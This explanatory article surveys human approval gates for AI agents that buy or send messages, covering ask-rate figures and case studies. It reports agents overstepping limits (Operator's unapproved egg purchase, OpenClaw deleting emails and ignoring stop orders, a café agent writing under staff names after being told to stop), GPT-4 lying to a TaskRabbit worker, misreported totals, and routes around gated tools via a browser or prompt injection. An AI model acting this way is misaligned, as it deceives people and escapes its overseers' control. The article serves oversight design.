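# Human sign-off before purchases and messages in live AI agent experiments

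## What human sign-off is and where it sits in an experiment

Human sign-off is a person's explicit decision on whether an action that an AI agent has proposed may take effect. Each decision covers one particular action, such as placing an order or sending an email to a given address. Companies build sign-off into products that shop or handle email for their customers, and researchers use it when they let an agent act in the real world. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call it runtime approval and distinguish it from other ways of restraining an agent, such as writing rules in advance or restricting the folders and services that the agent can reach. A $300 limit on a payment card is one such restriction and, unlike sign-off, works when nobody is available to respond.

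### Agents and live experiments

An AI agent is a language model plus software that turns the model's output into actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a system of four parts: the model, the harness, the environment where the actions take effect, and the person or institution that hands over the task and the authority to do it. The harness is the software around the model, and it holds the tools, the passwords and any approval step. On this view, changing an agent's permissions can matter as much as changing its model.

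Google's documentation for its Computer Use tool, which lets a model operate a browser or a phone, describes a loop. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns a suggested action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The application performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model for the next action. Because the application performs each action, the developer can make it wait for a person's approval first.

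Many tests of agents need no one to sign off, because the agent's actions affect nothing outside the test. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how ready online shops are for agents that buy, lists WebShop and WebArena among the benchmarks that use simulated or copied websites, and WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench among those that moved the tasks onto live sites. Researchers can undo an order placed in a copied shop by resetting the database. Zhu and Cai separate cases where researchers can restore the state and know whom it affects from cases where the consequences spread beyond the test.

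A live agent experiment is a study in which an AI agent can affect real accounts, money or people outside the study. Using a live website isn't enough, since an agent that only reads restaurant menus on public pages affects almost nobody. The experiment becomes live if the agent is also given a card number and a mailbox.

### Which actions have consequences

Suppose a research group gives an agent a mailbox and a payment card, and asks it to organise an evening talk for thirty people, with food. The agent searches for caterers, compares menus and drafts an invitation, all of which stays within the experiment. Then it proposes to order $280 worth of sandwiches and to email the speaker. The order and the email are outbound actions, meaning actions that reach beyond the experiment.

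An outbound action is consequential if it spends money, reaches other people or is hard to undo. The sandwich order spends money. The email costs nothing, but it reaches a stranger under the group's name.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent actions into twelve classes, graded by reversibility and consequence. Drafting an email for a person counts as fully reversible, sending a message to an outside party as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible. The same invitation therefore changes class when the agent sends it.

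The grading is complicated by the fact that an action can become harder to reverse over time. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy of what actions on a phone screen do to the world, points out that some messaging apps let a sender retract a message only within a couple of minutes, and that a customer can simply cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. A reversal can also leave traces, such as a confirmation email for a cancelled order. The research group can probably cancel the sandwiches until the kitchen starts work. If the speaker has already read the wrong date, a correction will help but can't undo her having read it.

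She has also never agreed to take part in the experiment. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people an agent affects from the person who gave it the task, since the two may have no contact. Neither the speaker nor the caterer will see a request for approval, so whoever signs off is deciding partly on their behalf.

### From proposal to report

Sign-off on the speaker's email runs through five steps: proposal, pause, display, decision, and execution with a report back to the agent.

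**Proposal.** The model's output names a tool, such as one for sending email, and fills in the address, subject and text. A careful experimenter has the software record every action the agent attempts in a proposal log before the reviewer decides. Otherwise, refused actions may be missing from the data.

**Pause.** In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a saved state from which it can later continue. The saved state is needed because people can take a long time to respond. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes agents that notify a person by email or chat and resume once the approval arrives. Deadlines can pass during the wait, such as a caterer's cutoff for next-day orders.

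**Display.** The approval prompt shows a person the proposed action and asks for a yes or no. The sample program in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a companion guide, prints the agent's name, the tool's name and the tool's arguments, then waits for a "y" or an "n". For an email this is quite informative, because the arguments are the email itself. For the catering order they might be a product code and a quantity, and the organiser has to find out what the code stands for. If the agent promised the speaker a fee in an earlier message, she can't take that into account when the prompt shows only the travel booking.

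**Decision.** The reviewer approves, refuses or fails to answer. Developers have to decide beforehand what happens if no answer comes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company agent systems, lets the organisation choose whether a timed-out request ends the action or leaves it on hold. OpenAI advises developers of security agents to block the action if the review times out. Its kit also lets a reviewer extend an approval to the rest of the run. This is convenient, but its scope is easy to underestimate because the approval then applies to the tool. An organiser who chooses this option for the speaker's invitation also approves every later email in that run, whoever the recipient.

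If the reviewer approves an action, the software performs it and returns the result to the model. If the reviewer refuses, the model receives a refusal message, which the developer or reviewer can word. "Refused, keep it under $200" may well lead to a different next proposal than "Refused", so a reviewer who adds such an instruction starts to steer the agent as well as stop it. The result returned to the model can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues list actions whose success nobody can check from the screen, and an agent may continue as if it had ordered dinner when the caterer never received the order.

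Sign-off can come too late even when all five steps run correctly. Zhu and Cai warn of prompts that appear after the meaningful decision has been made. For example, on Monday the organiser might quickly approve a message promising the speaker a hot dinner, and on Thursday the agent might propose to pay for it. Refusing the payment then would mostly lead to an apology, because the speaker has already been promised the dinner.

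### What happens if the agent does not ask

Experimenters can create the pause in three ways, which differ in what happens when the agent acts without proposing the action to anyone first.

The lightest form of human sign-off is to train or instruct the agent to ask first. For example, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, as asking the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email. The same model chooses the action and asks for approval, so if it doesn't ask and there is no other safeguard, the purchase or email goes through without sign-off. Wang and colleagues dismiss written rules that only the agent itself applies as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

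An enforced gate is software that holds an action until a person approves it, whether or not the agent chooses to ask. In OpenAI's kit, the developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the software checks for that mark just before the tool runs. The protection depends partly on the rule that decides when approval is needed. The company's documentation includes a toy email tool that needs approval only if the subject line contains the word "spam"; under that rule, the speaker's invitation would be sent without review. The protection also depends on whether the agent can take the same action another way. Zhu and Cai note that an agent with both structured tools and a browser can get round its controls through the browser, unless the same policy covers both. For example, an agent with a gate on its food-ordering tool might still place the order through the form on the caterer's website.

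Some systems are hybrids, in which an automatic judgement picks the actions that need approval and software holds them until the user responds. In Google's tool, an internal safety system labels a suggested action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If the action needs confirmation, the developer's own code must get the user's approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a research prototype of a web agent, includes a written instruction for a language model to judge whether a proposed action needs approval. Under that instruction, a click that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase needs approval, as does any action the model is unsure about, but an ordinary web search does not. In both systems, an action wrongly judged not to need approval goes through much as if the agent had never asked.

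The third possibility is to give the agent no means of acting. A human proxy is a person who carries out an action that the agent requests but cannot perform. The research group could keep its card and have the agent write to an assistant, who places the order or declines to. In Project Vend, where Anthropic had a Claude model run a small office shop, employees of the firm Andon Labs restocked the shelves at the model's request. The agent cannot take such an action without the proxy, but the proxy does more than approve it. The assistant who places the sandwich order also picks a delivery slot, notices that two guests are vegetarian and perhaps corrects the date without mentioning it.

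Who recruits the proxy also matters. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can post a task, accept an applicant and release the payment. A person the agent hires this way can do things its software can't, and the experimenter may never know about the hire.

### Measuring the agent and the reviewer

Sign-off can fail because nobody asks the reviewer or because the reviewer approves a bad action, and each failure has its own measure. The ask rate is the share of actions needing approval for which approval is requested. If the event involves ten such actions and the agent asks about nine, the ask rate is 90%. AI companies call this recall in their system cards, the documents that describe the safety testing of their models. The catch rate is the share of bad actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses. If four of the prompts contain a bad action, such as an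 order for 300 sandwiches instead of 30, and the organiser refuses three of them, the catch rate is 75%.

The two combine by multiplication:

share of bad actions stopped = share of bad actions shown × catch rate

If the agent asks about bad actions as reliably as about good ones, sign-off stops about 68% of the bad actions in the example (0.90 × 0.75), and roughly a third go through. That assumption may be optimistic, since a model that mistakes a risky action for a routine one is likely not to ask about it. An enforced gate raises the share of actions shown to the reviewer to 100% for every action it covers, but it doesn't change the catch rate.

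Some bad actions are overreach rather than blunders like the 300 sandwiches. Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user or experimenter asked for, as when the group asks for food and a speaker and the agent also books a photographer. If the photographer is good and the price is fair, the approval prompt can look entirely in order, because it doesn't have to show that nobody asked for a photographer.

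Approval fatigue is the fall in a reviewer's attention as approval prompts accumulate. For example, the organiser reads Monday's catering order line by line, but by the fortieth prompt on Thursday she presses yes at once. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which frequent prompts lead to reflexive clicking and fewer prompts risk irreversible damage. Rubber-stamping is approving without judging the action, and it can happen from the first prompt, as when the organiser accepts the first order because the agent's summary sounds confident. If approval records show consistently reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as one that handles the whole task alone and calls for help when uncertain, even if its configuration requires a person's approval at every material step.

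A research group considering sign-off for a live experiment therefore needs to find out how much harm it prevents, given what agents ask about and what reviewers refuse, and how much it changes what the experiment measures. Once the organiser has refused the 300 sandwiches, the group can't learn whether the agent would have noticed the mistake and cancelled in time. The group wanted to test whether an agent can organise an event, but its results now describe an agent supervised by an attentive organiser.

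## How consumer agents ask before buying or sending

In a consumer agent, the model that does the shopping usually also decides when to ask the shopper for approval. OpenAI has reported how often its models ask when they should since January 2025, which gives eighteen months of figures. These come from shopping and office tasks rather than experiments, but a research group that gives a commercial agent a payment card and an email account starts with much the same trained behaviour.

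### Operator's rules

OpenAI based the rules for Operator on a distinction between tasks and actions. A task is what the user wants done, such as getting a new pair of shoes. Actions are the steps towards it, such as searching for shoes, opening the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI graded both by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result.

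OpenAI trained the model to stop and ask the user just before the final step of actions such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. The model doesn't have to ask before searching or opening the checkout page or, by the same logic, before adding shoes to a cart, which the shopper can easily undo. The user therefore gets one question, when the size, price and address are all on the screen. By then the agent has also made most of the choices, so an organiser who first sees a sandwich order at checkout hasn't seen the caterers that the agent passed over.

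OpenAI gives two examples of what Operator asks. In one, the agent says it has drafted an email to a named address and asks whether to send it. In the other, it says it has selected all the emails under a certain label and asks whether to delete them. The first question shows the user who will get the email, but the second would read the same if the agent had selected the wrong emails, so the user has to check the screenshot.

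On some websites, such as email services, OpenAI's Operator has a safeguard called watch mode. Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and the user can resume the work on returning. Watch mode ensures that somebody is there to intervene, but it doesn't require them to decide anything. It also suits short tasks better than an experiment that runs for weeks, since somebody would have to watch the mailbox the whole time.

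OpenAI trained Operator to refuse the riskiest tasks, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks. The model refused 94% of these tasks in a set of artificial test cases. This safeguard also depends on the model recognising that a task is high-risk.

### What the first tests measured

To find out how often the agent went wrong by itself, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

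- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the model wrongly removed email labels in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a food delivery order with the wrong item

Of the five serious errors, only the email and the food order involved outbound actions. The medication reminder was arguably the most dangerous, but it never left the user's account, so a rule that covers only money and messages would miss it. The sample is also small, and with 5 serious errors in 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

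In a second test, OpenAI gave the model, now with its safeguards, 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. The model asked before acting an average of 92% of the time, so roughly one time in twelve it went ahead where the policy required it to ask. OpenAI didn't publish the rate for each category, so some could be much lower.

OpenAI also claims that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%, but does not show how it arrived at the number. If the model asks for sign-off 92% of the time, users would have to refuse about 98% of the bad actions it asks about to stop 90% overall. A lower refusal rate would be enough if the model asked more reliably about the most harmful actions, which is possible. OpenAI reports no test of how users responded to the prompts, so the 90% is best read as an estimate of what confirmations could do with a very attentive user.

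### Ask rates since Operator

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI (2025) reran the confirmation test on the new version and reported an ask rate of 94%, with the model asking before every financial transaction in the test set. In July the company released ChatGPT agent, which combines Operator's browser with research and programming tools and has since absorbed Operator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an ask rate of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent.

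The July figure of 91.0% may not reflect a decline, because the measurement seems to have changed. The same card gives the two Operator models 90.8% and 92.1%, down from their previous scores of 92% and 94%. OpenAI also calls the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, presumably cases where the agent had asked properly but the test marked it down. The agent did better on the actions OpenAI considers critical, asking before 100.0% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

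Three OpenAI system cards continue the series with a revised test: the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and Sol is the largest.

| Model or product | Date | All actions needing approval | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | not reported | not reported |
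| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The general rate at which models ask for approval has hardly changed in eighteen months, although the models improved a great deal at other things. The remaining cases may be disputable, with the model and the test disagreeing about whether an action needs approval, which would put a perfect score out of reach. Or models may keep missing the same awkward kinds of action. The published averages are consistent with both explanations. The 2026 cards also omit the number of test cases, so the fall from 100% to 98% on financial transactions could reflect only a few cases.

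A model can also get a high ask rate by asking too often. One that asked before every click would score 100%, because the confirmation scores don't penalise unnecessary requests. OpenAI tracks those requests separately, in tests based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and lists them among deceptive behaviours.

The number of unapproved actions in a live experiment depends on how many actions the agent takes as well as how often it asks. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions that need approval during a study and has a 93% chance of asking each time, independently of the others. It will act without asking about three times on average, and the chance that it asks all 40 times is about 5%. Even at 99%, the rate for high-stakes messages, the chance that at least one of 40 messages goes out without approval is about one in three. Real failures probably cluster, because a model that misjudges one kind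 of action will tend to misjudge it again. In that case, some studies would have no failures and others would have many.

The test cases may also differ from what a research agent encounters. The blogger thezvi, commenting on the April figures in *GPT 5.5*, worries that good results on the actions OpenAI marked as important may not carry over to "things we did not know to look for". The risks of shopping for shoes are fairly predictable, but an agent running an event for a month might offer a stranger a speaking fee or sign up for a ticketing service that starts charging later.

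A model that usually asks before acting may still take actions the user did not intend. OpenAI found that in programming tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates remained low. For GPT-6 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims a significant drop in unauthorised transactions and destructive actions compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tenten, a site for developers, reports that unintended behaviour during computer use fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra in an internal OpenAI test. If those second-hand numbers are right, Sol had a 98% ask rate for financial transactions on one test but frequent unintended behaviour on another. A group choosing a model would want both figures, because an ask rate counts only the cases that the testers had already marked as needing approval.

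### Who sets the policy

For the first Operator, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Since GPT-5.4, it has instead trained the model to follow a policy given as text at the start of a session, so the company can correct the policy without retraining. Developers who build the model into their own software through the API can supply their own policy alongside OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions. Ordinary ChatGPT users could not do so when GPT-5.4 came out. According to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, OpenAI has since described controls that let organisations limit which websites and applications Astra may use, and set when a person must confirm a consequential action.

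According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, the model only proposes each action, and the developer's code obtains any confirmation. The developer can therefore add further approvals in that code, for instance before any action on a caterer's website.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, suggests what a policy should contain and sorts actions by how much say the user should have in them.

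| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand the step over to the user | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Always ask immediately before acting | Confirming a financial transaction; sending or posting something; deleting data; changing who has access to an account |
| Go ahead if the original request explicitly allowed it | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading files; accepting a browser's permission request |

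If a research group adopted this policy unchanged, its agent would ask before placing the sandwich order and again before emailing the speaker. The group could also permit file uploads in its first instruction. That general permission would not cover a guest list with phone numbers, because OpenAI recommends that the agent share sensitive data only if the user has approved that specific use.

The guide's advice on timing is "Do not ask early". The agent should complete as much of the task as it safely can and ask when the next action would create a risk. Sensitive data is an exception because OpenAI counts typing it into a form as transmitting it. If the caterer's form has a field for the speaker's mobile number, the agent has to ask before filling it in.

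OpenAI also allows the agent to group several risky actions into one question, provided they are imminent and well defined. One approval could cover thirty invitations with the same text, but it shouldn't cover any follow-ups, because nobody yet knows what they will contain. Each question should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data.

Developers can paste much of this advice straight into an agent's instructions. But a group that rewrites the policy loses some of the evidence for it, because OpenAI presumably measured its ask rates with its own policy in place. If the organiser adds "always ask before promising anyone a fee", there is no published figure for how often the model will comply, so the group has to test that itself.

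Researchers who use the ChatGPT product instead of the API also have trouble finding out afterwards what the agent tried to do. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says that the compliance logs for business customers include conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer. Those logs therefore can't serve as a record of what the agent proposed to do, although screenshots stay in the conversation history until the user deletes them.

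### A purchase that Operator did not ask about

In February 2025, within weeks of Operator's release, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked the agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He described the result in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services. Those accounts stored his credit cards, so logging in also gave the agent a way to pay.

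Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, which came to $31.43 with the tip and fees. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records this as a purchase the user hadn't authorised, made despite OpenAI's stated safeguard.

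OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. Fowler's remark about adding eggs may have been ambiguous, since he had allowed the agent to fill a cart and the purchase was only a few clicks away. Outsiders can't tell whether the model misread his permission or failed to apply the confirmation rule.

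The purchase also went beyond Fowler's request, which was only for a search. A confirmation test could miss this kind of error, because testers who write shopping tasks will naturally check whether the agent asks at checkout, and a price comparison should never reach checkout. Three months later, the o3 version of Operator asked before every financial transaction in OpenAI's test set. That result is encouraging, but it would be more relevant to Fowler's case if the test set included searches that an agent might turn into purchases.

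Operator then reported the total as $19.68. Fowler suspected that Instacart's checkout screen had hidden some of the fees. If the agent had asked for approval and quoted its own total, he might have approved a price nearly $12 too low. In another of his tests, Operator announced an internet plan for $13 a month when the page offered $13 off his current bill. An agent that misreads the page will repeat the mistake in its approval prompt, and a user who relies on the prompt has no way to notice.

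### An instruction that disappeared

A year later, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

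Yue posted screenshots that, according to Krebs on Security (2026), show her pleading with the agent by instant message and ordering it to stop. The deletions continued until she ran to the computer hosting the agent. This account comes entirely from Yue's own posts, and no outside party seems to have examined the agent's records.

Dataconomy attributes the failure to the size of the inbox, which triggered a process that removed her safety instruction. This fits how long-running agents work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software around it typically replaces older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "don't action until I tell you to", the model continues without it because it is no longer in the model's input.

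Deleting email isn't an outbound action, but an instruction to ask before sending would have been just as vulnerable. The weeks of good behaviour are the most relevant part for experimenters because a small pilot with a test account, though a sensible precaution, would not have revealed this fault. It appeared only when there was enough text to push the instruction out. Live experiments also tend to grow from a short trial with a few messages to a run of several weeks with a full mailbox.

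### Why an instruction to ask is weaker than a gate

Fowler relied on behaviour that OpenAI had trained into the model, and Yue relied on an instruction she had typed. Neither had software that would pause the action if the model failed to ask. If OpenClaw's software had required approval before each deletion, the loss of Yue's instruction would have mattered much less, because the software would have stopped at the first deletion and waited for her answer. Her order to stop would also have worked better as a command to the software, because the model might not act on a message.

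Prompt injection is another reason to keep the gate outside the model. In this kind of attack, somebody plants instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the agent will follow them. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such scenarios that had worked on earlier versions, and 23% still worked on the finished model, compared with 62% without safeguards. OpenAI calls confirmations "speed bumps for potential attackers", and in one of its examples Operator asks before opening a survey link from a malicious email. But planted text that can make a model send an email may also make it act as if the user has already agreed. A gate in the software doesn't process the email's text, so the planted instructions have no effect on it.

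OpenAI put one automatic check outside the acting model, a separate monitor that pauses Operator when the screen seems to contain a prompt injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. However, the monitor looks only for signs of an attack, and Fowler's egg purchase did not involve one.

Approval gates are harder to build for agents that use a browser. A gate on a dedicated email tool can hold every call to that tool, but a browser agent mostly produces clicks. A later version of OpenAI's computer-use guide shows an action that is just a left click at position 405, 157, which selects a search box. A click that places an order would have the same form. To hold the order but allow the search, the application has to work out what is under the cursor, and developers often leave that judgement to a model.

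Bundled actions also make approval harder. The preview version of OpenAI's computer-use tool returned one action at a time, while the current version returns a batch for the application to run in order. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write short programs to operate the browser, and each program can contain many clicks, loops and conditions. If a single program fills the cart and places the order, a check that runs only between programs would not stop the purchase. A reviewer could inspect the program first, but an event organiser may not be able to tell from the code that it spends $280.

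OpenAI therefore tells developers to put controls in the application and the execution environment as well as in the model's instructions. It recommends an isolated browser, a list of permitted sites and actions, limits on steps or cost, and a way to cancel. Some of these are much easier to enforce than a rule about clicks. Keeping the card number out of the agent's browser would have prevented Fowler's egg purchase. The research group could do the same, so that its agent can fill a cart but can't pay until the organiser enters the number.

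Entering the card number works as sign-off only if the organiser looks at the checkout page first. The page shows the caterer's total, including the delivery fee, which the agent may have left out of its message to her.

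## People who review or carry out an agent's requests in experiments

In several well-known live agent experiments, a person acted as a human proxy who carried out the agent's requests, such as typing in the card number for a purchase. In others, a person read the agent's messages before they went out, or the agent dealt with the public directly without review. The experimenters' accounts describe who could have refused an action and what else that person did. None reports what share of the agent's mistakes that person caught, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

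### The researcher who worked GPT-4's browser

ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, announced its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). In a famous episode, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied when the worker asked whether it was a robot. METR later published much of the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example* and marked the part that a researcher had written.

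The prompt gave the agent a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown, and told it to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha. 2Captcha solves captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and opening an account requires solving one. Hiring a human and using a false name were therefore the researchers' ideas. The model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and wrote every chat message.

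The agent couldn't use the website directly because METR hadn't yet built a browsing tool. Instead, a researcher read the agent's commands, such as "click on Log in", carried them out and typed back a description of the resulting page. If a command was ambiguous, the researcher was "fairly forgiving" in interpreting it.

The researcher's largest contribution came after the worker had opened the account. The agent tried to log in, ran into another captcha and wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself. That would have failed, because another instance couldn't see images either. The researcher deleted this step and wrote a new one, pointing out that the worker knew how to solve captchas. The agent then returned to the chat and asked the worker for help.

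The worker solved one captcha from a screenshot, but the site produced a second, and the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether "Mary" was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, a lie nobody had suggested. The researcher had to type the message into the chat and send it.

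The researcher could therefore have stopped the lie, but METR gives no sign that refusing was part of the job. The group wanted to know what the model would do, and at that stage it let people help the agent past trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. An experimenter who carries out an agent's requests has a reason to let a bad action through, because refusing it ends the observation.

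The agent left the worker a five-star review and a 10% tip, then went back to enter the second solution and found that the captcha had expired. The researcher only then ended the run, because they didn't want to press the worker further.

METR later changed its rules. In the tests that *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports, nobody helped an agent that got stuck, and people altered its behaviour only to get past the model's refusals. This is almost the opposite of sign-off, because the person steps in when the agent declines to act.

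### The shop's suppliers and staff

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the first phase of an experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. According to its prompt, people at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the shop's vending machine for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free.

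The prompt didn't mention that Andon Labs also played the wholesalers. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, and its messages to suppliers went to the people running the experiment.

This protected outsiders. On 31 March 2025, Claudius hallucinated a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". With a working email account, it might have contacted other firms.

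The arrangement did much less to protect the shop from Claudius's own decisions. Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in its net worth. If a helper had refused unprofitable orders, the helper would have been running the shop, and Anthropic would have learned little about Claude. No one reviewed what Claudius told its customers over Slack, the office messaging system, either. For a time it asked them to send payments to an account it had hallucinated.

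By the second phase, the agent ran on newer Claude models and had a real web browser. Anthropic still didn't give it a means of payment, "to ensure it always checked with a human before making purchases", according to the company's second report on the shop, also called *Project Vend* (2025). The company doesn't report how many purchases these people turned down, or why.

The interventions that Anthropic describes concerned promises, which Claudius could make without a payment tool. A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius was ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a member of staff as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and a colleague told it that it had no authority to employ anyone. The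 two people who corrected Claudius worked in the same office and, as far as Anthropic's account shows, were not designated reviewers.

Anthropic also tried an automated approver, an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash that managed Claudius and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Cash approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and denied over a hundred. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Cash had called the onion contract "brilliant", which suggests that a second copy of the model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer who knows about the onion law.

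Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of businesses that deal with real suppliers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that these businesses have no human "decision-makers", although the company directly employs people to do the physical work. Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The barista is human*, that baristas brew the coffee at the company's Stockholm café while an agent called Mona runs the business. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café's kitchen, which has no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff could decline to do so, but by then the supplier had delivered the eggs.

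In the first phase of Vend, Andon Labs employees would have received an order like that and could have asked about it. In Stockholm, the suppliers had to handle corrections, and Mona often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel something. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name because it expected officials to answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it used another colleague's name. Like Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, the order to stop worked only if the agent followed it.

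### What a proxy adds to an agent

A proxy supplies common sense, often without meaning to. For example, a person ordering 120 eggs for an agent knows whether the kitchen has a stove and will probably ask before buying them.

Some of this help is visible in published accounts. *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* comes from AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals on the internet. The organisers had asked the agents to put on a live event. On about day 20 the agents were still looking for a venue, so the organisers told them to stop searching and pick a park, and one agent immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. The account therefore shows that a person solved the venue problem. It also records that the same agent had invented a mailing list of 93 people, and that all four agents searched for it for four days although several humans told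 them it had never existed.

Other repairs leave no record. METR printed the researcher's replacement for the agent's reasoning in a different colour, but it could not mark the small syntax errors that the researcher overlooked. A command that the researcher understood and carried out looks just like a correct one, even if an ordinary browser might have returned an error. Such repairs distort any measure of how well the agent performed, so a research group that uses a proxy would have to record the agent's exact request alongside what the proxy did.

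The GPT-4 researcher also controlled what the agent learned about the world. The agent saw each web page only as text the researcher typed back, so it would have missed any warning the researcher left out. Human assistants also control what an agent learns, on a smaller scale. If an assistant reports having "ordered the sandwiches" but leaves out the delivery time, the agent may invite the guests for the wrong hour.

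Finally, a proxy is slow. METR thinks the last captcha plausibly expired because of the human in the loop. If so, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to its ability. The delay matters much less for restocking a fridge, and it can even help, because the agent or somebody else can still correct an order while it waits for the assistant to return from lunch.

### Deals that nobody had to approve

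Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market for second-hand goods among 69 of the company's employees. Agents made all the decisions and people carried them out, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each had a budget of $100.

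After the interviews, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In the only one that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met and handed over the goods. The participants were human proxies in the sense that the agents needed them to exchange the goods, but they had signed up to carry out whatever their agents agreed. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone backing out, or say whether they could have.

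Anthropic left out human sign-off because it wanted to see how agents would trade on their own. It adds in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. He would almost certainly have caught the mistake if the agent had asked him to approve the purchase, because he only had to recognise the snowboard.

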